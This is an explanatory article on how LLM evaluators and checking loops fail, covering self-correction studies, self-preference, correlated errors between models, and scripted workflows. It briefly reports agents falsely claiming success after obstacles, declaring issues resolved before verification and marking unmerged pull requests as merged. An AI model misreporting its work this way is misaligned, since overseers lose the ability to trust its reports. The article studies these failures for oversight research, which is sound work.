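# Why language models miss each other's errors, and how scripted workflows limit hallucination

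## Generators, evaluators and the software around them

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text, using statistical patterns from a large body of writing. Many products call such a model dozens of times in a single job. One call plans the work, others search the web or write code, and another drafts the result. Because models make mistakes, developers commonly add another call that checks the draft and either approves it or sends it back. The drafting call is the generator, and the checking call is the evaluator, also known as a judge or verifier. The two may use different models, or the same model with different prompts.

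Evaluators often accept the errors that generators tend to make, so their approval is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems. One response is to give the models less to do. An ordinary program runs the job step by step, calls a model only where a step needs judgment, and checks what it can without a model.

### Hallucinations and process errors

A hallucination is a model output, stated as fact, that is false or unsupported by the material the model received. In *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023) distinguish faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the given material, from factuality hallucinations, which conflict with the real world. In one of their examples of a faithfulness hallucination, a model receives a passage that places the origin of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but its summary says the river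 rises in the "mountain ranges of central Africa".

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example of claims that are false about the world in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None of the models searched the web, and each gave a different title and a year, all of which were wrong.

A summary can have either fault without the other. A faithful summary of a mistaken source is false, and a summary may add a true fact that isn't in its source. An evaluator that compares a summary with its source can therefore catch the Nile error but still pass a falsehood that the source contains.

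Process errors, by contrast, concern what a system did. The system skips a step, repeats one, runs steps in the wrong order, or reports a step it never ran as done. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, describes the typical case, in which an agent (a model that acts through tools such as a browser or a command line) hits an obstacle and falsely reports success. Such a report is also a false statement, but because it is about the run, it can be checked against a log of the run.

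Terminology varies. *LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "control-flow hallucination" for an agent declaring a software issue resolved before the verifier has run. The terms are still worth keeping apart because the remedies differ. A program can guarantee that a step runs, but not that what a model writes during that step is true.

### The checking loop

A checking loop generates an answer, evaluates it and revises it until the evaluator accepts. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) describes an early and influential version in which one model does all three steps. One of its examples starts with a request for code that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to N.

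1. Generate. The model writes a function that steps through the numbers and adds them one at a time.
2. Evaluate. A second prompt asks the same model for feedback. It replies that the code is slow and that the formula N(N+1)/2 would be better.
3. Revise. A third prompt contains the request, the earlier drafts and the feedback on them, and the model rewrites the function around the formula.
4. Stop. The cycle ends after a set number of rounds (at most four in their experiments) or when the feedback contains a signal that nothing more needs fixing. The last draft is the output.

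If the stopping signal comes from a model, everything depends on its verdict, and there are four possibilities.

| | The output is correct | The output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator accepts | correct accept | false accept |
| The evaluator rejects | false reject | correct reject |

The two mistakes have unequal consequences. After a false reject, the loop runs again, which takes time and money and sometimes makes a good draft worse. After a false accept, the loop stops and the system outputs the error marked as approved.

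The false-accept rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that the evaluator accepts, is easy to confuse with the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. A user who sees only accepted outputs needs the second number, which also depends on the generator. Suppose an evaluator accepts 90% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones. If the generator is right 80 times in 100, the evaluator accepts 72 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, so about one accepted answer in eight is wrong. If the generator is right only 50 times in 100, the same evaluator accepts 45 correct answers and 25 wrong ones, so more than a third of the accepted answers are wrong.

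*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) reports error rates for a loop in which the model writes tests for its own programs and stops once a program passes them. About 16% of the programs that passed were wrong on MBPP, a benchmark of Python programming tasks, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval, a similar benchmark. On MBPP, 59% of the programs that failed the model's tests were correct. These figures are shares of the accepted or rejected programs, so they do not give the false-accept rate, which is the share of wrong programs that pass.

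Evaluators take several forms. In self-review, as in *Self-Refine*, the model that wrote the draft also criticises it. A separate judge is another model call with its own instructions and often its own tools. In a system described in March 2026 by an engineer at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a generator builds a web application and an evaluator clicks through the running application as a user would before grading it. The engineer had found that agents praise their own mediocre work, and that tuning a separate evaluator to be sceptical was easier than making a generator self-critical, although the separate evaluator still tended to be lenient. A panel combines several evaluators' verdicts on the same output. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposed drawing the panel from different models.

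### Why checking looked easier than writing

Many tasks are much easier to check than to do. Sudoku is a common example, and one of several Wei gives in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*. A puzzle takes a long time to solve, but checking a solution takes only a quick look at the rows, columns and boxes. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, alignment researcher Jan Leike gave this as a reason for optimism. He said that judging work is less difficult than producing it in many important areas. He counted alignment research among them, so AI could take over part of that research.

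Three papers from 2023 made this intuition common practice. Madaan and colleagues reported that self-review improved results by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks, but hardly at all in mathematics. Shinn and colleagues added a memory where the model records what went wrong on each failed attempt, and raised the share of HumanEval problems solved from 80% to 91%. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues looked for a cheap substitute for human raters. They found that GPT-4, then a leading model, agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other.

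That last figure did much to win acceptance for model judges, but it measures agreement about which of two answers people prefer, not how often a judge spots a falsehood. The same paper has an example of GPT-4 misgrading an elementary mathematics question that it could solve when asked separately. Even so, the designs are still in use. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) builds the *Reflexion* loop into a household assistant, with an evaluator that scores each action.

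There is also a mathematical version of the claim, from Kalai and colleagues. They turn a language model into a yes/no classifier that labels a text valid if the model assigns it a probability above a certain threshold. The test set is half valid texts and half random errors. Let err be the share of errors in what the model generates, and err_iiv the share of test texts that the classifier mislabels ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Then

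err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous texts, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after the first stage of training, and for many questions there are far more wrong answers than right ones. In those cases the model generates errors at roughly twice the rate at which it mislabels texts, or more. Generating is in that sense the harder job.

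This is only limited reassurance, because the inequality still allows err_iiv to be as high as about one half, which is no better than guessing. Take a person whose birthday never appears in the training text. There are 364 wrong dates for every right one and no pattern to learn, so the classifier does little better than a coin toss and the generator is nearly always wrong. An evaluator with the same training and no source to consult can't reliably correct it. Sudoku solutions are easy to check because the rules are explicit and complete, and a few lines of code can apply them. No such rules exist for checking whether a claim about the dissertation is true, so an evaluator without a source can only rely on the same information the generator used.

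The quality of a check depends on whether the evaluator fails in the same places as the generator. If two models each err on 10% of questions, and their errors are independent, both err on 1% of questions. Errors are correlated when two models, or two calls to one model, err together more often than independence would predict. The extreme case is a blind spot, a class of errors that an evaluator almost never catches, even in repeated attempts.

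### Harness and control flow

Generators and evaluators run only when other software, the harness, calls them. The harness builds the prompts, runs the tools, keeps state between calls and controls what happens after each reply. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines an agentic model as a language model plus a harness. The word "harness" comes from horse tack by way of "test harness", a term for software that runs other code under controlled conditions. The term "harness engineering" came into use in February 2026, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026).

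People still disagree about what "agent harness" covers. Macedo uses the term only for software with a loop in which the model reasons, acts and observes the result, which excludes a fixed pipeline. *Agentic Large Language Models* defines it more broadly as code that wraps around the model and controls how it is called, so a pipeline counts. The broader definition is more useful for comparing the two designs, since both need such code and differ in how much that code controls.

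The model may or may not decide the control flow, which is the order of steps in a run, including its branches, loops and stopping conditions. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, December 2024) makes the distinction that most later discussion follows. It separates workflows, in which models and tools follow "predefined code paths", from agents, in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". People also speak loosely of an agent's workflow, so "code-run workflow" and "model-run workflow" are clearer names for the two designs. Schluntz and Zhang recommend code for well-defined tasks that need predictability, and agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict how many steps the work will take.

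A code-run workflow uses the model only in leaf calls, which are single bounded requests with set inputs and a set form of output, such as "summarise this page in five sentences". The program can also run deterministic checks, which are tests in ordinary code that always give the same result for the same input. A deterministic check can test whether a quoted sentence occurs in a given page, but usually not whether the page supports the conclusion that someone draws from it.

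Real systems mix the two designs. When a model runs the workflow, code often limits the number of turns. In the checking loop that Schluntz and Zhang call "evaluator-optimizer", code sets the order of the steps, but a model's verdict may decide whether the loop repeats. Asking whether the program or the model makes each decision is more useful than sorting whole systems into two categories.

*Building an internal agent* describes a workflow at the company Imprint, where staff post links to pull requests (proposed code changes awaiting review) in a chat channel. A model-run workflow read the last ten messages, looked up each request and marked those already dealt with as "merged". It mostly worked, but it sometimes marked requests that nobody had merged, and then nobody reviewed them. In response, Imprint had a Python script decide which tools to call, with the option of calling a model where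 that helps. Imprint still starts every workflow as a model-run one and rewrites it in code if it proves too unreliable or too slow. The account shows why a team might switch, but it gives no error rates for either version, so readers can't tell how much switching helps.

### Eight sources and a cited report

Qi and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a task that needs no clever planning: fetch eight web pages, summarise each one and produce a report. When a model runs the job, it chooses after every step whether to fetch another page, summarise or start writing. In their diagram, it fetches the first page twice, skips the fifth or stops early. When code runs the job, a three-line loop fetches all eight pages, and inside the loop the model only summarises. The diagram shows how a model-run job can go wrong but does not measure how often this happens.

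Suppose the report must also cite the page each claim comes from. Both kinds of error can now occur. The system may list page five as a source without ever opening it, which is a process error. The summary of page three may contain a figure that isn't on that page. In the final text, a finding from page six may be attributed to page two, or a false statement may be repeated accurately from page seven. An evaluator then reads the finished report, finds it fluent and well organised, and approves it.

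How much should that approval raise confidence in the report, given that the evaluator may have the same weaknesses as the model that wrote it? If ordinary code handles the fetching, the looping and the decision to stop, which of these errors disappear?

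## What happens when a model checks its own work

Suppose one model wrote the cited report on the eight web pages and then reviewed it. Its approval is evidence that the report is correct only to the extent that the model would have rejected it if it had errors. But most of what causes a model to make an error in a draft also affects its review.

### Why the second pass repeats the first

When a model checks its own answer, it uses the same weights that produced the answer. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and they determine how probable it makes each continuation of a text. Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened. The right answer is 1921, but the model gives 1912 a probability of 60% and 1921 only 25%, so it usually writes 1912. A second call then asks the model whether 1912 is correct. The same weights produce the verdict, and they still make 1912 more probable.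 If the verdict simply followed those probabilities, the model would approve 1912 and reject 1921.

Self-review sometimes works because a request to check is a different text from the original question and may bring out something the question did not. But the model's training data are the same for both calls, so if most of the pages about a bridge had the wrong year, a second call is unlikely to correct it.

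A model checking its own work tends to repeat its interpretation of the task too. If asked for a company's profit, a model may report the figure before tax when the user wanted the figure after tax. An evaluator with the same instruction will probably interpret it the same way, find the figure on the page and confirm it. In many loops, the review also happens in the same conversation, so the evaluator's prompt contains the draft and the reasoning behind it. This influences the review because a language model tends to continue a text consistently with what came before. Using a fresh session removes that influence but not the others.

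A model may accept its own error for at least three reasons. It may lack the knowledge to recognize the error in any setting. It may have the knowledge, and readily correct the same error in a user's message, yet leave it uncorrected in its own output. Or it may prefer text that resembles its own, whether or not that text is correct. Giving the model a source to consult helps when it lacks the knowledge, while a different prompt may be enough when it has the knowledge but doesn't use it. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by counting false accepts alone, so it matters a lot what they compare the count with.

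### Early tests of self-correction

Self-review had a good reputation in 2023, after *Self-Refine* and *Reflexion*. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one behind the hallucination survey, asked why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the correct answer the first time. They had models answer a question, review the answer, and answer again using the review, for up to two rounds. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge).

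| Model and test | First answer | After two rounds of self-review | Self-review with the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

In the last column, the experimenters used the known answers to stop the loop as soon as the model was right. This kind of loop can't turn a correct answer into a wrong one, and each extra round gives the model another chance to fix a wrong answer. Some earlier gains, including some in *Reflexion*, came from loops like this. They show how much a perfect evaluator would help, rather than what the model can do alone.

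When GPT-3.5 checked its work without the answer key, it kept its first answer to about three quarters of the GSM8K problems. It changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than it fixed wrong ones. On CommonSenseQA, where the wrong options tend to sound plausible, asking the model to look for problems pushed it towards another option. Its accuracy collapsed there because it rejected correct answers, not because it accepted wrong ones. Leniency therefore doesn't fully explain the model's poor checking, since its verdicts depended too little on whether the answer was right.

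Huang and colleagues also reran one of the *Self-Refine* tasks, in which the model writes text that meets set constraints. With the original prompts, self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1 because the feedback prompt included instructions that the first prompt lacked. With those instructions in the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1.

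These models and the percentages are long out of date, but the lesson about new information holds up better because it doesn't depend on how good the model is.

### Errors that a model corrects only in someone else's text

The drop in accuracy doesn't show whether GPT-3.5 couldn't detect its mistakes or didn't check for them. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests this by placing the same wrong answer either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues as though it had written the error itself. Everything else is identical. In one example, the question is 1 + 1 and the planted answer is 3. The model objected and answered 2 when the error was in the user's message, but ended its turn without correcting the error when it was in its own reply.

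The benchmark has 286 trivial items like this one, 1,313 GSM8K solutions into which another model had written a mistake, and 448 solutions with genuine errors by language models. For each model, Tsui compares how often it reaches the right final answer in the two positions:

gap = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Across 14 open models, none running in a reasoning mode, the success rate is on average 64.5% lower when the error is in the model's own reply than when it is in a user's message. Tsui calls this gap a "self-correction blind spot", but the gap is relative, so a model can have one and still correct many of its own errors. Llama-3.1-8B had a gap of 97% on GSM8K, where it recovered from 65% of the errors in a user's message and 2% of those in its own reply. Qwen2.5-7B had a gap of only 18% on the trivial items, and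 Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, averaged 41%.

This is strong evidence that models can fail to correct errors that they are able to correct. It is weaker evidence about how often that happens in practice, because the models did not make the planted errors themselves. The latest version of the paper still reports the 64.5% figure and adds a test on natural errors. Tsui took mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed each model its own mistakes in a user's message. The models then corrected 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and question set.

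That range is a lower bound on the errors that a model had the knowledge to catch. Changing position did not help with the other nine tenths or so. The cause is unclear, though missing knowledge is the obvious explanation. Given these smaller numbers, the 64.5% figure does not guarantee that relabelling a draft will expose most of its errors.

Adding the word "Wait" after a planted error shrinks the gap by 89.3% on average. Tsui traces the problem to the example conversations that developers use to train chat models, which contain very few corrections. In several widely used collections, the median example has no words such as "wait" or "however" that might mark a correction. In two large collections of text from reasoning models, the median example has 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. When Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B further on 5,306 examples from such a collection, the gap shrank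 by 76.0%, and the success rate on GSM8K errors in the model's own reply rose from 2% to 36%.

Tsui also recorded the internal activity of two small models on the same error in each position, took the average difference, and subtracted it while the model was processing an error in its own reply. Llama-3.1-8B then recovered from 26% of the GSM8K errors, compared with 2% when the change had the same size but a random direction. So the position of the text in the conversation itself has an effect. Adding "Wait" barely moves the activity in that direction but still works, which suggests a second mechanism, not yet characterised.

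The models in this test did better when the draft was in the prompt, which is where a separate evaluator receives it. The draft's placement therefore doesn't explain the failures that remain.

### Leniency and one's own wrong answers

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested self-checking on medical images. Six fairly small open image-and-text models answered questions from five datasets, and each model then judged its own answers in a fresh context. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

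The evaluators accepted right answers only slightly more often than wrong ones. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on right and wrong answers, was between 52% and 60% depending on the dataset, where random guessing would give 50%. This implies that they accepted a little over 80% of the right answers. The models had answered about 41% of the questions correctly. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that about 45% of the accepted answers were right, some four percentage points higher than the share among all answers.

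A model may have a high false-accept rate on its own errors simply because it approves almost everything. To test this, Jin and colleagues had each of the six models judge the wrong answers of all six, using the same prompt and hiding which model had written each answer. The resulting generator-evaluator matrix contains 122,364 judgments of 20,394 wrong answers, so every acceptance in it is a false accept.

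They then fitted a statistical model to the odds of acceptance. It accounts for each evaluator's general leniency, how convincing each generator's errors are to evaluators in general, the dataset, and the question. An extra term measures any remaining effect of the evaluator and generator being the same model.

For all six evaluators, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high when the answer was the evaluator's own (p < 0.001 in each case). Suppose an evaluator accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. It would then accept 78% of its own wrong answers if the odds were 2.32 times as high, and 93% if they were 8.53 times as high. General leniency can't explain this difference, because it would raise acceptance of other models' wrong answers too.

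A general preference for one's own answers might explain the own-error effect in the large matrix. Jin and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The evaluators favoured their own answers in both groups, but by 7.1 percentage points more on average when the answer was wrong (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0). Results varied widely between models. The difference was 26 points for Gemma 4, while Phi-4 showed a 7-point difference in the opposite direction. In a companion analysis of odds, no single model's result remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The own-error effect in the large matrix is solid, but the smaller test only suggests that it is separate from general self-preference.

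A model may accept its own wrong answer because it is usually the one its weights make most likely, which would explain the result without favouritism. Another model's wrong answer often conflicts with that answer, so the model is more likely to reject it. Jin and colleagues do not establish the mechanism, but another of their experiments fits this explanation. They gave the models the image and question again, without the earlier conversation or answer. In 79.0% of cases where the first answer had been wrong, the new one was the same as the error or compatible with it. Under stricter scoring, only about 8% of the new answers were correct.

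Asking the model a narrower question worked better. MirageCheck has the model answer again without seeing its first answer. If the two answers disagree, it turns the disagreement into a specific question about the image, such as which side a finding is on. A fresh call answers that question without seeing either of the earlier answers, and a last call decides which of them the observation supports. This lowered the average false-accept rate to 39.5% and raised balanced accuracy to 61.2% without changing the model's weights, but the evaluator still accepts about two in five wrong answers.

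Medical images are a hard case. Five models accepted 22 to 34 percentage points fewer of their own wrong answers on samples of ordinary images than on medical ones. The 71.0% figure should not be applied to text or to much larger models, though the design of the matrix is easier to reuse.

### When agreement with oneself is a bad sign

A developer might draw the opposite conclusion and look for a model whose reviews agree with its drafts, since it would at least apply the same standard twice. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) measures this kind of self-agreement in ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model produces something meant to have a given property, then judges in a separate call whether the result has it. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then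 answers the rewritten question. The tests cover 491 concepts, such as Bayes' rule and myocardial infarction, and scores run from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement.

Models with similar benchmark results differed widely. To find out whether self-agreement goes with reliability, Mancoridis and Hitzig turned to a collection of clinical mistakes by language models that physicians had confirmed as errors. For 440 pairs of a model and a medical concept, they related the share of these mistakes that the model repeated, Y, to its accuracy on a medical exam, A, and its self-agreement, C:

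E[Y] = logit⁻¹(β₀ + β₁A + β₂C)

The coefficient on self-agreement, β₂, was positive (1.116), so higher self-agreement goes with more repeated mistakes at the same exam accuracy. A self-agreement score higher by 0.2 corresponds to about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

The result has a p-value of 0.036 when the calculation allows for similarities among results on the same concept and among results from the same model (two-way clustering). Allowing only for similarities within concepts makes the evidence look much stronger, with a p-value below one in a million. The first figure is more sensible because results from the same model resemble each other, and there are only ten models.

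The link also holds only between models. Models with more self-agreement overall tended to repeat more of the confirmed mistakes. Mancoridis and Hitzig repeated the regression with model fixed effects, which give each model its own baseline and so compare its results on one concept with its results on another. The coefficient fell to 0.147 (p = 0.66). A hospital therefore can't use the scores to find a model's weak spots. If a model agrees with itself more about triage than about drug interactions, that does not indicate where it will make more mistakes.

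The study compared only ten models, so any other difference between them could explain the result. The result also depends heavily on one of the twelve tests, in which a model writes a correct answer with an incomplete justification and then judges it. Without that test, the association is much weaker. Mancoridis and Hitzig also could not fully separate self-agreement from a general tendency to answer yes, and an evaluator that answered yes to everything would look very consistent. The finding is a good reason not to treat a model's approval of its own work as a sign of reliability, but it is fairly weak evidence that consistency makes models worse.

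### Do models favour their own writing?

Self-preference is the most familiar explanation for lenient self-review, but the evidence for it has weakened as controls have improved. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 compare summaries of news articles. All three tended to prefer their own summaries, and GPT-4 could identify its own with 73.5% accuracy. When further training made GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 better or worse at recognising their own text, their preference for it rose or fell roughly in proportion.

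The experimenters also labelled the summaries with their sources and then swapped the labels. On one of the two news collections, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched to preferring the summary labelled with their own name, but on the other the swap made no clear difference. A larger problem is that there is no single correct summary to compare against, so a model that prefers its own summary may simply have written the better one.

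*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested models' preference for their own answers in mathematics, factual questions and code, where answers can be checked. Much of the preference was deserved. Better generators were better judges, and strong models mostly chose their own answers when those answers were correct. But on a set of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer in 55% of all comparisons and in 86% of those where its own answer was wrong and the other right. Stronger models made fewer errors but were more likely to prefer their own answer when it was wrong. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also tries to separate this preference from answer quality, by subtracting an outside judgment of each answer from the score the model gives itself.

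Neither correction accounts for the difficulty of the question. A model that has just failed a problem may be bad at judging any answer to it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by keeping the question and the better answer but replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. The judge then shows self-preference only to the extent that it favors its own wrong answer over the better one more than it favors the other model's.

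Across 37,448 comparisons, 89.6% of the self-preference in earlier experiments disappeared, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. The remaining self-preference was uneven across models. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama-3.3-70B had given its own wrong answers an average probability of 65%, 23 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers, although this estimate rests on only 58 questions. The much smaller Llama-3.2-3B gave its own wrong answers a lower probability than other models' wrong answers.

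Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found no self-preference when the judge did not know who had produced the work. Controlling for quality and severity revealed a small bias against the judge's own work. But labeling work "self" raised its scores and labeling it "other" lowered them, regardless of who had produced it. Hiding the author is easy and removes this labeling bias, but it doesn't help when the judge can't answer the question.

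The correction by Roytburg and colleagues removes much of the evidence that models favour their own answers. But most of that correction is little help to someone who relies on the verdict, because the judge still chose the wrong answer. If the judge can't solve the problem, it may also miss another model's error.

This result is in some tension with the matrix in *Verification Mirage*, which also compares a model's errors with those of others and shows a large effect in every evaluator. The difference in tasks may matter. Jin and colleagues showed one answer at a time, whereas Roytburg and colleagues always put a better answer beside the wrong one. An evaluator in a checking loop usually sees only one draft.

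### What reasoning models can correct

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and they often stop, go back and try something else. They are the best evidence against the claim that models can't correct themselves. In Tsui's tests, these models corrected their own errors almost as often as a user's, and sometimes more often. Qwen3-14B can run with reasoning on or off using the same weights. It recovered from an average of 12% of the errors in its own reply with reasoning off and 84% with it on, so it already had the knowledge to correct many of the errors it missed. Adding only the word "Wait" raised DeepSeek-V3's recovery rate from 57% to 90%, about the same as that of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

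The "Yet" in the title of the 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, "Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet", was justified, because some language models can now correct their own reasoning. The reasoning models in Tsui's tests date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

It is less clear whether reasoning also makes verdicts fairer. Chen and colleagues found that long reasoning before a verdict made models less likely to choose their own wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues found an inconsistent benefit under their stricter comparison, and Qwen models often showed more self-preference after reasoning. However, they told ordinary models to think step by step rather than testing models specially trained to do so.

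A model can correct errors in its own reply as often as errors in a user's message and still miss about half of both. A small version of DeepSeek-R1, with 8 billion parameters, recovered from 48.9% of genuine solution errors when they appeared in its own reply and 49.1% when they appeared in the user's message. Longer working can expose an arithmetic mistake because the later steps stop fitting together, but it wouldn't expose a wrong title for Adam Kalai's dissertation this way, because the title contradicts nothing else on the page.

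## Errors that different models share

A developer who distrusts self-review can give the draft to a model from another company. That model has different weights and wasn't part of the conversation that produced the draft. It might give the correct title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, or interpret "profit" as profit after tax. But if both companies trained their models on the same mistaken web pages about the bridge, the second model will probably also approve 1912.

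### A precedent from software

Software engineers had the same idea decades ago with N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority output. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, using 27 programs written by students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile.

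In one million random test cases, 23 of the 27 programs succeeded more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. By Knight and Leveson's formula, there would have been only about 126 cases of shared failure if the programs had failed independently at the same rates.

A common education doesn't seem to explain the shared faults, since all those examined turned up at both universities. One step in the task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle between them can be either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer tested for only one of the two. The programmer with the most experience of real-time systems also shared several faults with others.

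Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. They also suggested that compilers and tests remove one person's careless slips more easily than widespread misconceptions, so the faults that survive testing are more likely to be shared. Both ideas apply to language models. The experiment covered only one small program, and they concluded only that the method may be less reliable than it would be if faults were independent. Some proponents of the method disputed the work, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

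### Measuring shared error

The rate at which two models agree is a poor measure of shared error, because good models agree mostly because both are right. If two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, both will be right on about 81% of the questions.

A simple alternative is to count how often two models give the same answer on questions they both get wrong. If each question has four options, three of them wrong, models that chose among the wrong options at random would match a third of the time.

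Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use all the questions and subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Their measure is called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

κ_p = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the observed agreement, and c_exp is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. A score of 0 means that the models are no more alike than independent ones, and a positive score means that they make similar mistakes. If the models have accuracies a₁ and a₂ and every question has m options, then

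c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (m − 1)

Suppose two models each get 90% of four-option questions right and agree on 88% of them. Chance agreement is 0.81 + 0.01/3, or about 0.813, so CAPA is (0.88 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.36. Now suppose two weaker models, each right half the time, also agree on 88%. Chance agreement is only 0.333, so CAPA is 0.82, which means the weaker pair is much more alike despite the same raw agreement.

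The full version of CAPA uses the probabilities that models give each option rather than just their top choices, so two models that split 51 to 49 and 49 to 51 between the same two options count as similar. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, unlike an older measure called error consistency. This matters for checking because an evaluator that picks a different wrong answer will probably still reject the draft.

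*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) scores shared failure between two models using every question that at least one of them gets wrong. The score goes down when one model errs and the other answers correctly. Measuring only agreement on wrong answers leaves out these questions, which are the ones where a second model is useful.

### How often models give the same wrong answer

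Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured agreement on wrong answers with data from two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both are wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Chance agreement is lower on HuggingFace because most of its questions have ten options. Nearly every pair of models on both leaderboards agreed more often than chance.

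Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, by about 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 on HELM. On HuggingFace, sharing an architecture added about 8 more points. But more accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. A developer who replaces a weak evaluator with a strong one from another company may therefore lose some of the independence gained by changing companies. Choosing models from different companies also doesn't guarantee independent errors. On HELM, a Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

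The chance figures are calculated as if all wrong options were equally tempting. But exam questions often have one especially plausible wrong option, so some of the agreement comes from the questions rather than from similarity between the models. This makes little difference to someone relying on an evaluator, since the evaluator picks the plausible wrong option either way. Mistakes in the answer key are a bigger problem for the measurement. When the key is wrong, two good models that both give the right answer are counted as sharing an error, which might account for part of the link between accuracy and shared errors.

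Models also share errors on tasks without fixed options. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés suited job descriptions. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the differences from human ratings correlated at about 0.65. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

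### How shared errors distort a judge's scores

Kim and colleagues tested how shared errors affect evaluation by using one model's answers as the key to grade the others. Suppose this judge model is right on 80 of 100 questions and grades one weaker and one stronger model.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and the judge agrees | 55 | 77 |
| Right, but the judge disagrees | 5 | 13 |
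| Wrong, with the same answer as the judge | 9 | 4 |
| Wrong, with a different answer from the judge | 31 | 6 |
| **True score** | **60** | **90** |
| **Score from the judge** | **64** | **81** |

The weaker model gains from the errors it shares with the judge. The stronger model also gains a little that way, but it loses more on questions that it can answer and the judge can't, so the true gap of 30 points shrinks to 17. These numbers are invented, but Kim and colleagues found that each judge did inflate the scores of models less accurate than itself and lower the scores of more accurate ones. The inflation was often largest for models from the judge's own company.

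Most judges read an answer and give a verdict without comparing it with a prepared answer of their own. To test this arrangement, Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard exam, in their own words. Nine judges then marked each answer right or wrong without an answer key. The models also took the exam in multiple-choice form, which gave an accuracy for each model and a CAPA score for each pair of judge and model.

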